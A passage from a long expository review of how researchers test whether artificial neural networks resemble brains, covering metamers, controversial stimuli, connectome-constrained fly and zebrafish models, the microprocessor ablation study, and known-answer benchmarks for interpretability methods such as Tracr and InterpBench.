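AlexNet provided the features for the V4 experiment, and people had trouble recognising its metamers. These results are compatible because the two experiments test for different errors. Control fails if the model responds to something the neuron ignores, whereas people have trouble recognising metamers if the model ignores something they use.

Controlling a few neurons requires only that the model contain the features those neurons respond to, but a person may need many others to recognise an object. Suppose an image has two properties, *a* and *b*, and people need both to recognise the object. A neuron fires at a rate of 5*a*, and a stage of the model represents *a* but discards *b*. Raising *a* from 1 to 3 raises both the predicted and the actual rate from 5 to 15, so the model controls the neuron perfectly. But the stage responds identically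 to an image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and one with *a* = 1 and *b* = −4, which makes them metamers, and a person may be unable to recognise the object in the second.

The choice of stage might also contribute, since early stages have more recognisable metamers than late ones. To allow for this, Feather's metamer study compared each network's Brain-Score result for an area with people's recognition of metamers from the same stage. Across 26 vision networks, the correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For 17 hearing networks, the correlation with predictivity across the auditory cortex was −0.06. How well a network predicts brain activity is evidently a poor guide to whether it has human invariances.

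Researchers can also test invariances on single neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started from the image that should excite a V1 neuron most, then generated varied images that should excite it about as much. As controls, the researchers changed the most exciting image in random directions, keeping each control closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. When shown to mice, the controls produced only 55% as much activity as the varied images.

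The predicted invariances were therefore real features of the neurons and not just a result of similarity to the best image. The evidence is stronger for the average than for individual neurons, because only 20.8% of neurons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The result concerns an early visual area, so it does not contradict the metamer study, which tested recognition by people and found the large failures at late stages.

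### Images on which two models disagree

A metamer tests one model at a time. To choose between models, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019, *Controversial stimuli*) made images that two models classify differently. However a person classifies such an image, at least one of the two models must disagree.

Ordinary test images rarely distinguish between models because all good classifiers give them the same labels. A more accurate model may even be less like a person. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals partly by the type of camera used, since owners photograph pets with phones while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network would do well on similar photographs for a reason that has nothing to do with human vision.

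Suppose the aim is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. If *p* is the probability that a model assigns to a digit, the image's score is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min{ *p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7) }

For example, model A might assign 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while model B assigns 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7. The four numbers are then 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.8. Taking the minimum prevents one model's confidence from making up for another's uncertainty. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, changed the pixels to raise the score, and counted an image as sufficiently controversial if its score reached 0.75.

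They applied this to nine models that recognise handwritten digits, which form 36 pairs. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair, and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none, which matters because some images did not look like any digit.

When both models were discriminative, meaning that they had learned only to map images to labels, the controversial images often looked meaningless to people. The models confidently classified these images as different digits, so the result was evidence against both. Training one of the models on additional images without digits did not fix this problem.

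A generative model best predicted people's judgements. It learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well each digit could account for it. When the researchers paired such a model with a discriminative one, people almost always saw the digit that matched the generative model's answer. In a second experiment with small photographs of objects, a hybrid of the two types did best. None of the models fully explained the human judgements.

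The winning digit model also differed from most of the others in using a separate network for each digit. Golan and colleagues therefore built a discriminative model with ten separate networks, but its judgements were no closer to people's than those of the original. Features from a larger network trained on natural photographs did not beat the generative model. These controls make it more likely that the generative model did better because it learned the appearance of the digits.

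All nine models had learned the same task from essentially the same digits, so the experiment tests how people recognise digits, not what human vision was optimised for. It can rank only the models that the researchers included. To test claims about optimisation in the same way, researchers could train one network for object recognition and another for temporal prediction, synthesise images for which the two predict different V4 responses, and record the actual responses. If these matched only one network's predictions, that would be much stronger evidence than similar scores for both networks on photographs.

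### A response type suggested by a network

Researchers can also use a trained network to choose what kinds of neuron to look for. In *Convergent Temperature Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Haesemeyer, Schier and Engert (2019) studied larval zebrafish, which swim towards a preferred temperature. Earlier recordings had revealed four types of temperature-sensitive cell in the hindbrain. ON cells respond to warming and OFF cells to cooling. Within each group, some cells signal the temperature and others how fast it is changing.

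The researchers trained a network to predict the temperature a simulated fish would experience if it stayed still, swam straight, turned left or turned right. The network received the fish's temperature, speed and turning over the previous four seconds in a simulated heat gradient. A simple rule then selected the movement predicted to bring the fish closest to 26°C. Before training, the fish were on average 4.6°C from this target. Training reduced the average to 2.4°C, and using an evolutionary procedure to adjust how often the fish swam reduced it to 1.7°C.

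Each of the four known cell types had a counterpart in the network, with a correlation above 0.6. Haesemeyer and colleagues also found two common types of unit that nobody had described in the fish. One responded when heating started and again when it stopped. The other, which they called "integrating OFF", was most active at low temperatures and built up its response over successive drops in temperature.

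They searched their existing whole-brain recordings for cells resembling either unit. They found no good match for the unit that responded at the start and end of heating, but they did find cells resembling the integrating OFF unit. Most of these cells lay in a narrow band of the cerebellum. Searching a whole brain will always turn up some similar cells by chance, but chance matches should be scattered, so the clustering makes it fairly likely that these cells are a real type.

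The prediction came after the recordings but before anyone had looked for these cells, so checking it against the recordings was a real test, though a weaker one than a new experiment. One of the two predictions failed, and there was no reason beforehand, based on the network, to trust one more than the other. New recordings from other fish, with temperature changes chosen to separate the integrating OFF cells from the known types, would be a stricter test.

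Two further networks show how much the match depends on the modeller's choices. One was trained with rewards for approaching the target temperature. It navigated about as well as the predictive network, but it turned mostly to one side and circled, which the fish do not do. It also had no good counterpart for one of the four known cell types. The other was the predictive network restricted to the movements of the worm *C. elegans*, and its units developed different responses to temperature. This second result strengthens the case that the fish's cells reflect how the fish moves.

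## Adding the wiring diagram to task-optimised models

In the comparisons so far, researchers had to work out which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron. Haesemeyer and colleagues, for example, searched a whole fish brain for cells that responded like one unit in their network. Researchers can instead build the model from the brain's wiring, so that each unit stands for a particular neuron before training begins.

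A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal. To make one, researchers image the tissue with an electron microscope and trace each neuron through the images. The map shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds. A modeller can therefore use the connectome to fix which units in a model connect, then train the model on a task to set the unknown quantities.

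### A model of the fly's motion circuit

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added the wiring diagram to a task-optimised model of the optic lobe, the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes signals from the eye. The eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, each with a nearly identical column of neurons behind it. They combined several partial connectomes into one standard column and repeated it 721 times. The model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

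The voltage *Vᵢ* of each neuron follows the equation

*τ* d*Vᵢ*/d*t* = −*Vᵢ* + *V*₀ + *eᵢ* + Σ *α σ Nᵢⱼ f*(*Vⱼ*)

Here *τ* sets how slowly the neuron responds, *V*₀ is its resting voltage, and *eᵢ* is the light signal, which only photoreceptors receive. The sum covers every neuron *j* that connects to neuron *i*. *Nᵢⱼ* is the number of synapses between them, *σ* is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, and *α* is the strength of a single synapse. The function *f* is the ReLU, which turns negative voltages into zero.

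The connectome supplied *N*. The researchers worked out most of the signs from the genes that each cell type expresses, and guessed the chemical signal for a minority of types. Training determined only *τ*, *V*₀ and *α*. Neurons of the same type share *τ* and *V*₀, and *α* is the same for every connection between the same two types. Ten synapses from a cell of type Mi1 to one of type T4 are therefore always twice as strong as five, but training determines how strong five synapses from Mi1 are compared with five from another type.

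These assumptions leave 734 numbers to find. The table shows how the count falls as Lappalainen and colleagues add them one after another.

| Assumption added | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Every column is alike | 3,046,355 |
| Inputs come from at most five columns away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types linked in the connectome connect | 55,185 |
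| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The largest drop comes from the regularity of the fly's eye, which a mouse's cortex doesn't share. The detailed connectome accounts for the last two steps, which together reduce the number about 500-fold.

The task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving, in clips from an animated film. A small decoder network converted the fly model's activity into an estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, but the decoder received only the model's current activity, so the comparison had to happen within the fly model. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

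### What came from the wiring and what from the task

The researchers trained 50 models with the same wiring and focused on the ten with the lowest task error. They chose these ten without using neural data, so the choice didn't favour models that happened to match it. They then compared each unit in the models with its corresponding cell type, using results from 26 earlier studies. This comparison needs no regression or other fitted mapping, so it avoids much of the flexibility that made high scores hard to interpret in other studies.

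Some cells in the fly respond to brightening (ON cells) and others to darkening (OFF cells). Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, counting the two parts of one very large neuron separately. The median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to the direction of moving bright edges and T5 cells to the direction of moving dark edges, while the main cells that supply their input do not respond to direction.

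In untrained controls, which had the full wiring but random values for the other parameters, the models still predicted the ON and OFF preferences accurately, but they predicted direction selectivity poorly. The 32 correct preferences are therefore good evidence that the wiring and signs are right, but little evidence about the task. Training did improve the predictions of direction selectivity.

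Training could not make up for missing anatomy either. Models given only the connections between cell types, with everything else learned from the task, predicted activity poorly. Specifying which individual neurons connect was enough to predict that T4 and T5 cells are direction-selective, but predicting which direction each subtype prefers also required the number of synapses. The models needed measured connection signs to predict the ON and OFF preferences correctly. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not worsen the predictions. Merging all cell types into three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions as poor as with random parameters.

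This is some of the best evidence from any task-optimised model that these cells compute motion, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit was optimised for motion. The controls compare training on optic flow with no training, not with training on another task. Training the same wiring to recognise shapes would show whether direction-selective T4 cells depend on the task or appear whenever the circuit learns something useful. The wiring is also a product of evolution, and if evolution shaped it for detecting motion, a model that starts from it is partly adapted to the task before training.

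The choice of task matters because the optic lobe does more than detect motion. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the pattern of connections in the fly's connectome, without training a network on a task, to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing form and respond to the local orientation of a stimulus. Training a model only on optic flow does not reward it for giving any cell that role. The model's predictions for cells that nobody has recorded, such as the suggestion that five TmY types may detect moving bright edges, are therefore less secure than its success with T4 and T5 might imply.

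### Opposite mechanisms on the same wiring

Training did not always produce the same mechanism, even with the wiring and the task fixed. The 50 models fell into three groups according to how their T4c cells, a subtype that prefers upward motion in the real fly, responded to natural scenes.

| T4c cells in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
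| Not direction-selective | 5.357 |

In the correct models, a bright edge excites a T4c cell quickly through inputs from the centre of its receptive field. The same edge triggers slower inhibition through Mi4 cells, whose inputs come from further up. An edge moving upwards reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives, whereas an edge moving downwards triggers the inhibition first, which suppresses the response. Mi9 cells, whose inputs come from further down, also inhibit T4c, but they are OFF cells, so a bright edge doesn't trigger this inhibition. In the reversed models, Mi4 is the OFF cell and Mi9 the ON cell, so the inhibition comes from below and the preferred direction flips.

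The correct group had the lowest error, but only by 0.4%. Across all the models, those that did better on the task also tended to predict direction selectivity better (correlation 0.60), so task error is a useful guide but not sufficient on its own. Recording from a single T4c cell would identify the correct group and determine the tuning of three cell types, because every model with the right preference in T4c also had the right preferences in Mi4 and Mi9.

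The inhibition from Mi4 agrees with earlier experiments in real flies. For part of this analysis, however, the researchers selected models whose tuning already matched the recordings, so the agreement about mechanism is less independent than the agreement about tuning. In the best group of models, Tm4, one of the main inputs to T5, responded to a brief flash of light as an ON cell would, although it is an OFF cell. The equations leave out chemicals that change how a circuit behaves and direct electrical connections between neurons, and either omission could cause errors.

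Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because the fly's neurons are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer connection strengths to find. They tested this on artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each of which stood in for a brain. They gave a second network the same connections and signs as the original, but random starting strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between the responses of corresponding units was 0.85 when the original had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding a noisy measurement of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

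The fly model lies somewhere between these conditions, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections within a pair of cell types but not across pairs. The simulation is optimistic in that the second network learned exactly the same task as the first, whereas researchers have to guess which task shaped a brain.

### How many neurons to record

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theoretical work as finding that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, and that recording a small subset of neurons can distinguish between them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how small that subset can be.

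The researchers used pairs of recurrent networks. In each pair, a teacher network stood in for a brain, and a student network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its single units, such as how steeply each unit responds to its input. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few "recorded" teacher units and then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one from the circuit that tracks heading in adult flies.

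Recording a small number of units was enough for the student to predict the rest well above chance, but only when it had the wiring. The number needed depended on how many independent directions the activity varied in, not on the size of the network. For example, if the activity of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of three underlying signals, those signals can be recovered from a handful of neurons, and a handful would still be enough in a network ten times larger.

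In the earlier example of a neuron that copies a hidden one, a connectome would have exposed the mistake by showing that the recorded neuron has no connection to itself. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first to improve later predictions the most. However, "well above chance" is a modest standard, and the teacher is an artificial network too, so its units are simpler than real neurons.

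### A simulated zebrafish with a known circuit

In the fly, researchers can compare a model's predictions with recordings, but they cannot measure the true strength of every connection. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) uses an existing simulation of a larval zebrafish, in which these strengths are known. The simulated fish has cameras for eyes and swims in a virtual dish. Like real larvae, it turns and swims to follow moving stripes.

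The researchers recorded 36 units of the fish's neural circuit. Eight units in the early pretectum, a visual area, receive motion signals from the retina and hold them for a while. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine signals from the two eyes and have no memory of their own. Four command units then control how strongly the fish swims and which way it turns.

The stripes moved outwards for both eyes, inwards for both eyes, outwards for the left eye and inwards for the right, or the reverse. The researchers fitted and tested the models on three of these conditions, and held out the fourth to see how the models handled a new stimulus. Each model had to predict the activity of all 36 units over the next 256 time steps.

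One test used the true circuit as the model. When it received the signals from the retina, its error was as small as the computer's rounding allowed. Without them, its predictions were worse than those of a trivial baseline. Lueckmann and colleagues call this baseline the mean, but it repeats each unit's last value for the whole period.

The equations for the early pretectum explain this. While the fish is resting, each unit keeps 99% of its activity from one step to the next and gets the rest from the retina. With the retinal signal set to zero, only 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, of the activity remains after 256 steps. But in the recordings the stripes kept moving and the units stayed active, so repeating the last value predicted their activity better. Anyone who ranked models by their error on such data, without including the sensory input, would therefore choose a model with no mechanism over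 one with the correct mechanism.

For the main experiment, a language model wrote programs to predict the activity from the sensory input, and a search procedure repeatedly prompted it to revise promising ones. Each search could produce up to 500 programs. The instructions stated that the test would include visual patterns missing from the training data. In one search, the language model had no information about the circuit, while in the other it received a list of which early units connect to which late ones, without the strengths or signs of the connections.

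The researchers compared a program's connections with the true ones by calculating how much a small change in each unit would alter every unit at the next step. They also compared how activity faded after they switched units fully on. The table gives the errors for the best program from each search, with activity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Error | No information about the circuit | With information about the circuit |
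|---|---|---|
| Familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Held-out stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Fading of activity at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

On familiar stimuli, the program without circuit information had an error almost ten times lower than standard forecasting methods. On the held-out stimulus, its error was about 2,800 times higher. It had largely missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum, and had included connections among the late units, which have none in the true circuit. In effect, it relied on memory instead of the visual input that the fish uses. The program that was given the circuit's connections recovered which of them excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths.

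Lueckmann and colleagues' results indicate that a single held-out stimulus is not a strict enough test of mechanism, which weakens their suggestion that a low error on new stimuli is a strong sign of the right one. Among the 50 best programs from the search without circuit information, the median error on the held-out stimulus was 0.008, about 17 times lower than that of the program in the table. But their connections were still mostly wrong, with a median error of 7.58, almost as high as that program's.

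The improvement also cannot be attributed to the wiring diagram alone. The extra instructions included the division of the units into three groups in the right order, which groups depend on their own past, the visual input to each early unit, and the fact that swimming changes the dynamics. A connectome might suggest some of this, but not all. A third search, with only the list of connections, would have separated the effect of the wiring diagram from that of the other information.

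All these programs learned to reproduce recorded activity rather than to perform a task, so the study doesn't test whether a network optimised to follow moving stripes would develop the fish's circuit. But its warning that a model can predict activity accurately and still have the wrong connections also applies to task-optimised models, because they are usually compared with brains by how well they predict activity.

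The finding about signs is harder to transfer. The zebrafish programs could infer which connections excite and which inhibit because they had noise-free recordings of all 36 units. The fly models had no recordings, and training on the task was not enough to replace the measured signs. It is unclear how much of this information recordings of a few neurons could supply for a real brain with a connectome. Lueckmann and colleagues hope to find out once the connectome is available for a real zebrafish whose brain activity has already been recorded.

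## Testing the comparison methods on systems that are already understood

The researchers who used a simulated zebrafish knew the right connections, so they could tell that some accurate programs had the wrong ones. In known-answer tests, researchers use this kind of knowledge to judge methods of analysis.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience tools to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip from its overall design down to its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced its wiring and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulation, treating each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a neuron.

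The ablation experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and tested whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specific to any game, although a neuroscientist might conclude that the 186 transistors in the second row include specialists for Donkey Kong and for Space Invaders. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts two numbers while starting up. Breaking the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop any fourth game that subtracts.

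The ablation correctly identified which transistors each game needs, but this doesn't show what those transistors compute. Similarly, the units that mattered for faces when Dobs's team disabled them might perform some operation that recognising faces requires more than recognising objects does. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from ablation if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They used whole games because neuroscientists can rarely isolate one computation in a brain.

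Other tools gave misleading or unhelpful results. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much like neurons tuned to a stimulus. However, the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Another analysis tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In one game it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in another it linked two parts of the chip that work independently. A search for the main patterns of activity found the chip's clock signal, which is real but reveals little about how the chip computes.

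Jonas and Kording judged these results by whether they led towards the explanation an engineering student would learn. That is a high standard, and they had only a few seconds of data from each game. They accept that brains differ from processors, but point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it has one type of transistor, behaves without randomness and can be recorded completely. Their argument is convincing for ablation, because ablation results can mislead in the same way in any system that reuses its parts, but less so for tuning, because brain areas may well be more specialised than the parts of a general-purpose chip.

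### Artificial networks as a test bed

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better place to try out these tools, because their units work roughly as neurons do and training can make them perform tasks that animals perform. She adds that a network only has to satisfy the tool's assumptions to be useful for this, and need not otherwise work like a brain. For instance, a method for analysing brain rhythms would be hard to test on a network that has no rhythms.

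She also sees an advantage in nobody knowing in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, and may test their methods only on the simple mechanisms they already have in mind. She therefore proposes judging a method by whether it suggests a new experiment on the network and whether that experiment comes out as predicted.

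One of Lindsay's examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might separate its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If that account is right, removing the noise patterns should improve recognition. But an improvement would be fairly weak evidence about the mechanism, because removing noise could help even if the network never separates noise from digits itself. Testing the analysis on a system whose mechanism is already known is a stricter check. To address Lindsay's worry about bias, one team can build the system and another can analyse it.

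Lindsay and Bau (2023), in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, likewise argue that applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks would provide a "much-needed test" of those methods. Lindsay uses "neural systems understanding" to mean a single science of brains and artificial networks, which she told The Transmitter would benefit neuroscience most.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

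Han and colleagues tested the usual comparison between models and brains by replacing the brain with an artificial network. They used six image-recognition networks with very different designs: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, the transformer ViT-B/32, and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which combines information across image patches through fully connected layers.

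Each network was the target in turn, and all six architectures were candidates, so the candidates always included the target's architecture. The candidate with that architecture had trained on the same images as the target but started from different random weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the two networks were identical. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

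These conditions were much easier than those in a real brain. The networks had no noise, and Han and colleagues estimate that recording the same share of units as in typical monkey experiments would leave between 1 and 200 units per layer.

With regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When ResNet18 was the target, for example, the recurrent network CORnet-S could score highest. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. This error matters because neuroscientists have used better predictions by recurrent networks as part of the case for recurrent processing in the visual system.

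CKA did better, always giving the right architecture the highest score, although some wrong ones came close. When the researchers used every unit in the target instead of 3,000, the right architecture scored clearly higher than the others.

To measure how well a method separates the right candidate from the others, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (*s*(right) − mean *s*(wrong)) / (*s*(right) + mean *s*(wrong))

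Here *s* is the similarity score. If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. An index of zero means that the right architecture scores the same as the average wrong one. Because the index uses an average, it can be positive even when the method ranks a wrong architecture first. Suppose the right architecture still scores 0.8, but the five wrong ones score 0.85, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.57, so the index is 0.17, which is higher than in the first example even though one wrong architecture scores higher than the right one.

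The index depended heavily on the images. It was higher for synthetic objects and for two collections of more natural images than for images of texture and noise. This was true even in early layers, although the Brain-Score website uses texture and noise images to compare models with the early visual areas V1 and V2. The difference could be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind. Images gathered from the web worked as well as images from the collection used to train the networks, and often better.

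Researchers often want to identify a general feature of the brain's design rather than an exact architecture. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets, this time leaving out the target's own architecture. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer. For ResNet34, a convolutional target, the groups did not differ significantly in seven layers under CKA and in six under regression. The researcher's choice of example networks can therefore affect which kind appears closer to the target.

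Han and colleagues also scored a range of networks on real recordings from macaques. The scores varied little for V2, V4 and IT, with standard deviations of 0.021, 0.023 and 0.016. They varied more for V1, where networks with a first stage designed to imitate V1 clearly did best. AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. AlexNet resembles a second copy of itself far more closely than it resembles a monkey's brain, so a high regression score is evidently compatible with large differences in design.

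The known answer in these tests is the architecture. All the networks had learned to classify images, so the results don't show how well regression or CKA would identify the *task* a network was trained on. To test that, researchers would need to train one architecture on several tasks, use one of the trained networks as the target and check whether another network trained on the same task scores highest.

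### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the mechanisms inside artificial networks, face the same problem. Much of their work consists of finding circuits in transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims and proposes a common framework for evaluating them. To test their tools, researchers need transformers whose circuits they know.

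Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of operation. One changes each entry of a sequence separately, as a transformer's MLP blocks do, which are small networks that process one position at a time. The other selects which positions each position reads from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

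One of their programs calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". It marks each x with a 1, then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws a graph showing which operations depend on which.
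2. It lists the values that each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited.
3. It converts each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers in a workable order.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

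For the example program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Anyone testing an interpretability tool on this model can check whether the tool finds the mark and the fraction in the right places.

Trained transformers usually let variables share dimensions, so they can store more variables than they have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, with a penalty for changing the output of the model or of any layer. The example program worked as well with six dimensions as with 14.

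The compressed model for a number-sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compiled model represented each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to have used the value of a single dimension. Even this limited training had changed the representation, so the original program was no longer a reliable guide to how the compressed model worked.

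### Training a network to keep a known circuit

Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, which could make its circuits unusually easy to find. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with more natural weights that still had a known circuit, so they trained new transformers to imitate Tracr models. Their training rule also controlled which parts of the new networks carried out the computation.

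The rule relies on interchange interventions. To perform one, a researcher runs the network on a base input *b* but replaces the activity of one part with the activity it would have on a source input *s*. If that part really holds a certain variable of the program, the output should change exactly as it would if someone changed that variable in the program. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, rewards a network for this. Its loss is

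Σ Loss(*P*(*b*, *V* from *s*), *N*(*b*, *v* from *s*))

where *P* is the program, *N* the network, *V* a variable and *v* the part of the network assigned to it. The sum covers many pairs of inputs.

This loss ignores parts of the network that have no assigned variable. Suppose a program computes 3*x* + 2 and the variable is 3*x*. A network could compute 3*x* in an assigned unit and *x* and −*x* in two unassigned units, then add the three results and 2. The unassigned units cancel out, so the output is always right. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 2, swapping the assigned unit changes the output from 5 to 8, as it should. But swapping the first unassigned unit changes the output from 5 to 6, so a method that looks for parts that affect the output would include that unit in the circuit, which would count as an error under the answer key.

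Gupta and colleagues added a second loss to prevent this:

Σ Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*, *u* from *s*))

Here *y* is the correct output for *b*, and *u* is any part with no assigned variable. Swapping such a part must leave the output unchanged. Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output in networks trained without this term, but had little effect in networks trained with it.

The collection contains 86 transformers, 85 of which implement Tracr programs. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for GPT-2. That circuit identifies which name should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". The evaluation of circuit-finding methods used 16 of the models.

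Which parts count as the correct circuit still depends somewhat on the type of ablation. Only parts of the intended circuit mattered when the researchers replaced a part's activity with its average, but some other parts mattered too when they set the activity to zero. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. The second loss would allow this result, since an unassigned part can contribute a constant amount that swapping never changes but zeroing removes.

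### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods that score each connection or part of a network by how likely it is to belong to the circuit.

| Method | How it judges a connection or part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on each connection and measures the effect | Joint best |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect from slopes at several points | Not significantly different from ACDC |
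| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections it can switch off | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | Learns which heads and MLPs it can switch off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect from the slope at one point | Poor |

The measure of performance was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A randomly drawn score for ACDC would be higher than a randomly drawn score for subnetwork probing applied to parts about 74% of the time. Earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between these two methods. In one model, however, every other method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

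The poor result for plain edge attribution patching may come from how the researchers made the models. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until they satisfied both kinds of intervention perfectly. A gradient is the slope of the output as some activity *x* changes. Suppose the output is

1 / (1 + e^(−20(*x* − 0.5)))

Changing *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But the slope at *x* = 0 is only about 0.0009, so a method that uses that slope would estimate almost no effect. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 gives an estimate of 0.998, which is nearly right. This could explain why the version with integrated gradients did so much better. Ordinarily trained models may have larger gradients, in which case the plain version would do better on them than it did on InterpBench.

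A method can also rank connections well without correctly identifying the circuit. Suppose that a network has 10 connections in its circuit and 200 outside it, and that a method finds nine of the 10 but wrongly includes 5% of the others. It would return 19 connections, of which 10 are wrong. Its ROC curve would still look excellent, because the method has found 90% of the circuit with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Researchers studying an unknown network also have to choose where to cut off the ranking without knowing the true circuit.

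### A method that analyses a substitute

Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, needs this kind of check even more because it doesn't trace the original network directly. The researchers train a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the model's MLP blocks, then replace those blocks with it and trace the steps by which this replacement model reaches an answer. The resulting attribution graph shows how the steps influence each other on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

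The replacement could give the right outputs by different steps, as the compressed sorting model did. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on a mechanism that was already known, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. With a known mechanism, researchers can check the traced steps against an independent account instead of checking only the replacement's outputs.

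A disagreement between the tracing method and the known answer counts against the method if researchers built the mechanism themselves, but if they found it in a trained network by earlier analysis, the earlier account could be wrong or incomplete instead. Gupta and colleagues make this point about circuits found by hand, including the GPT-2 circuit they simplified for their own collection.

### Whether built systems are too unlike trained ones

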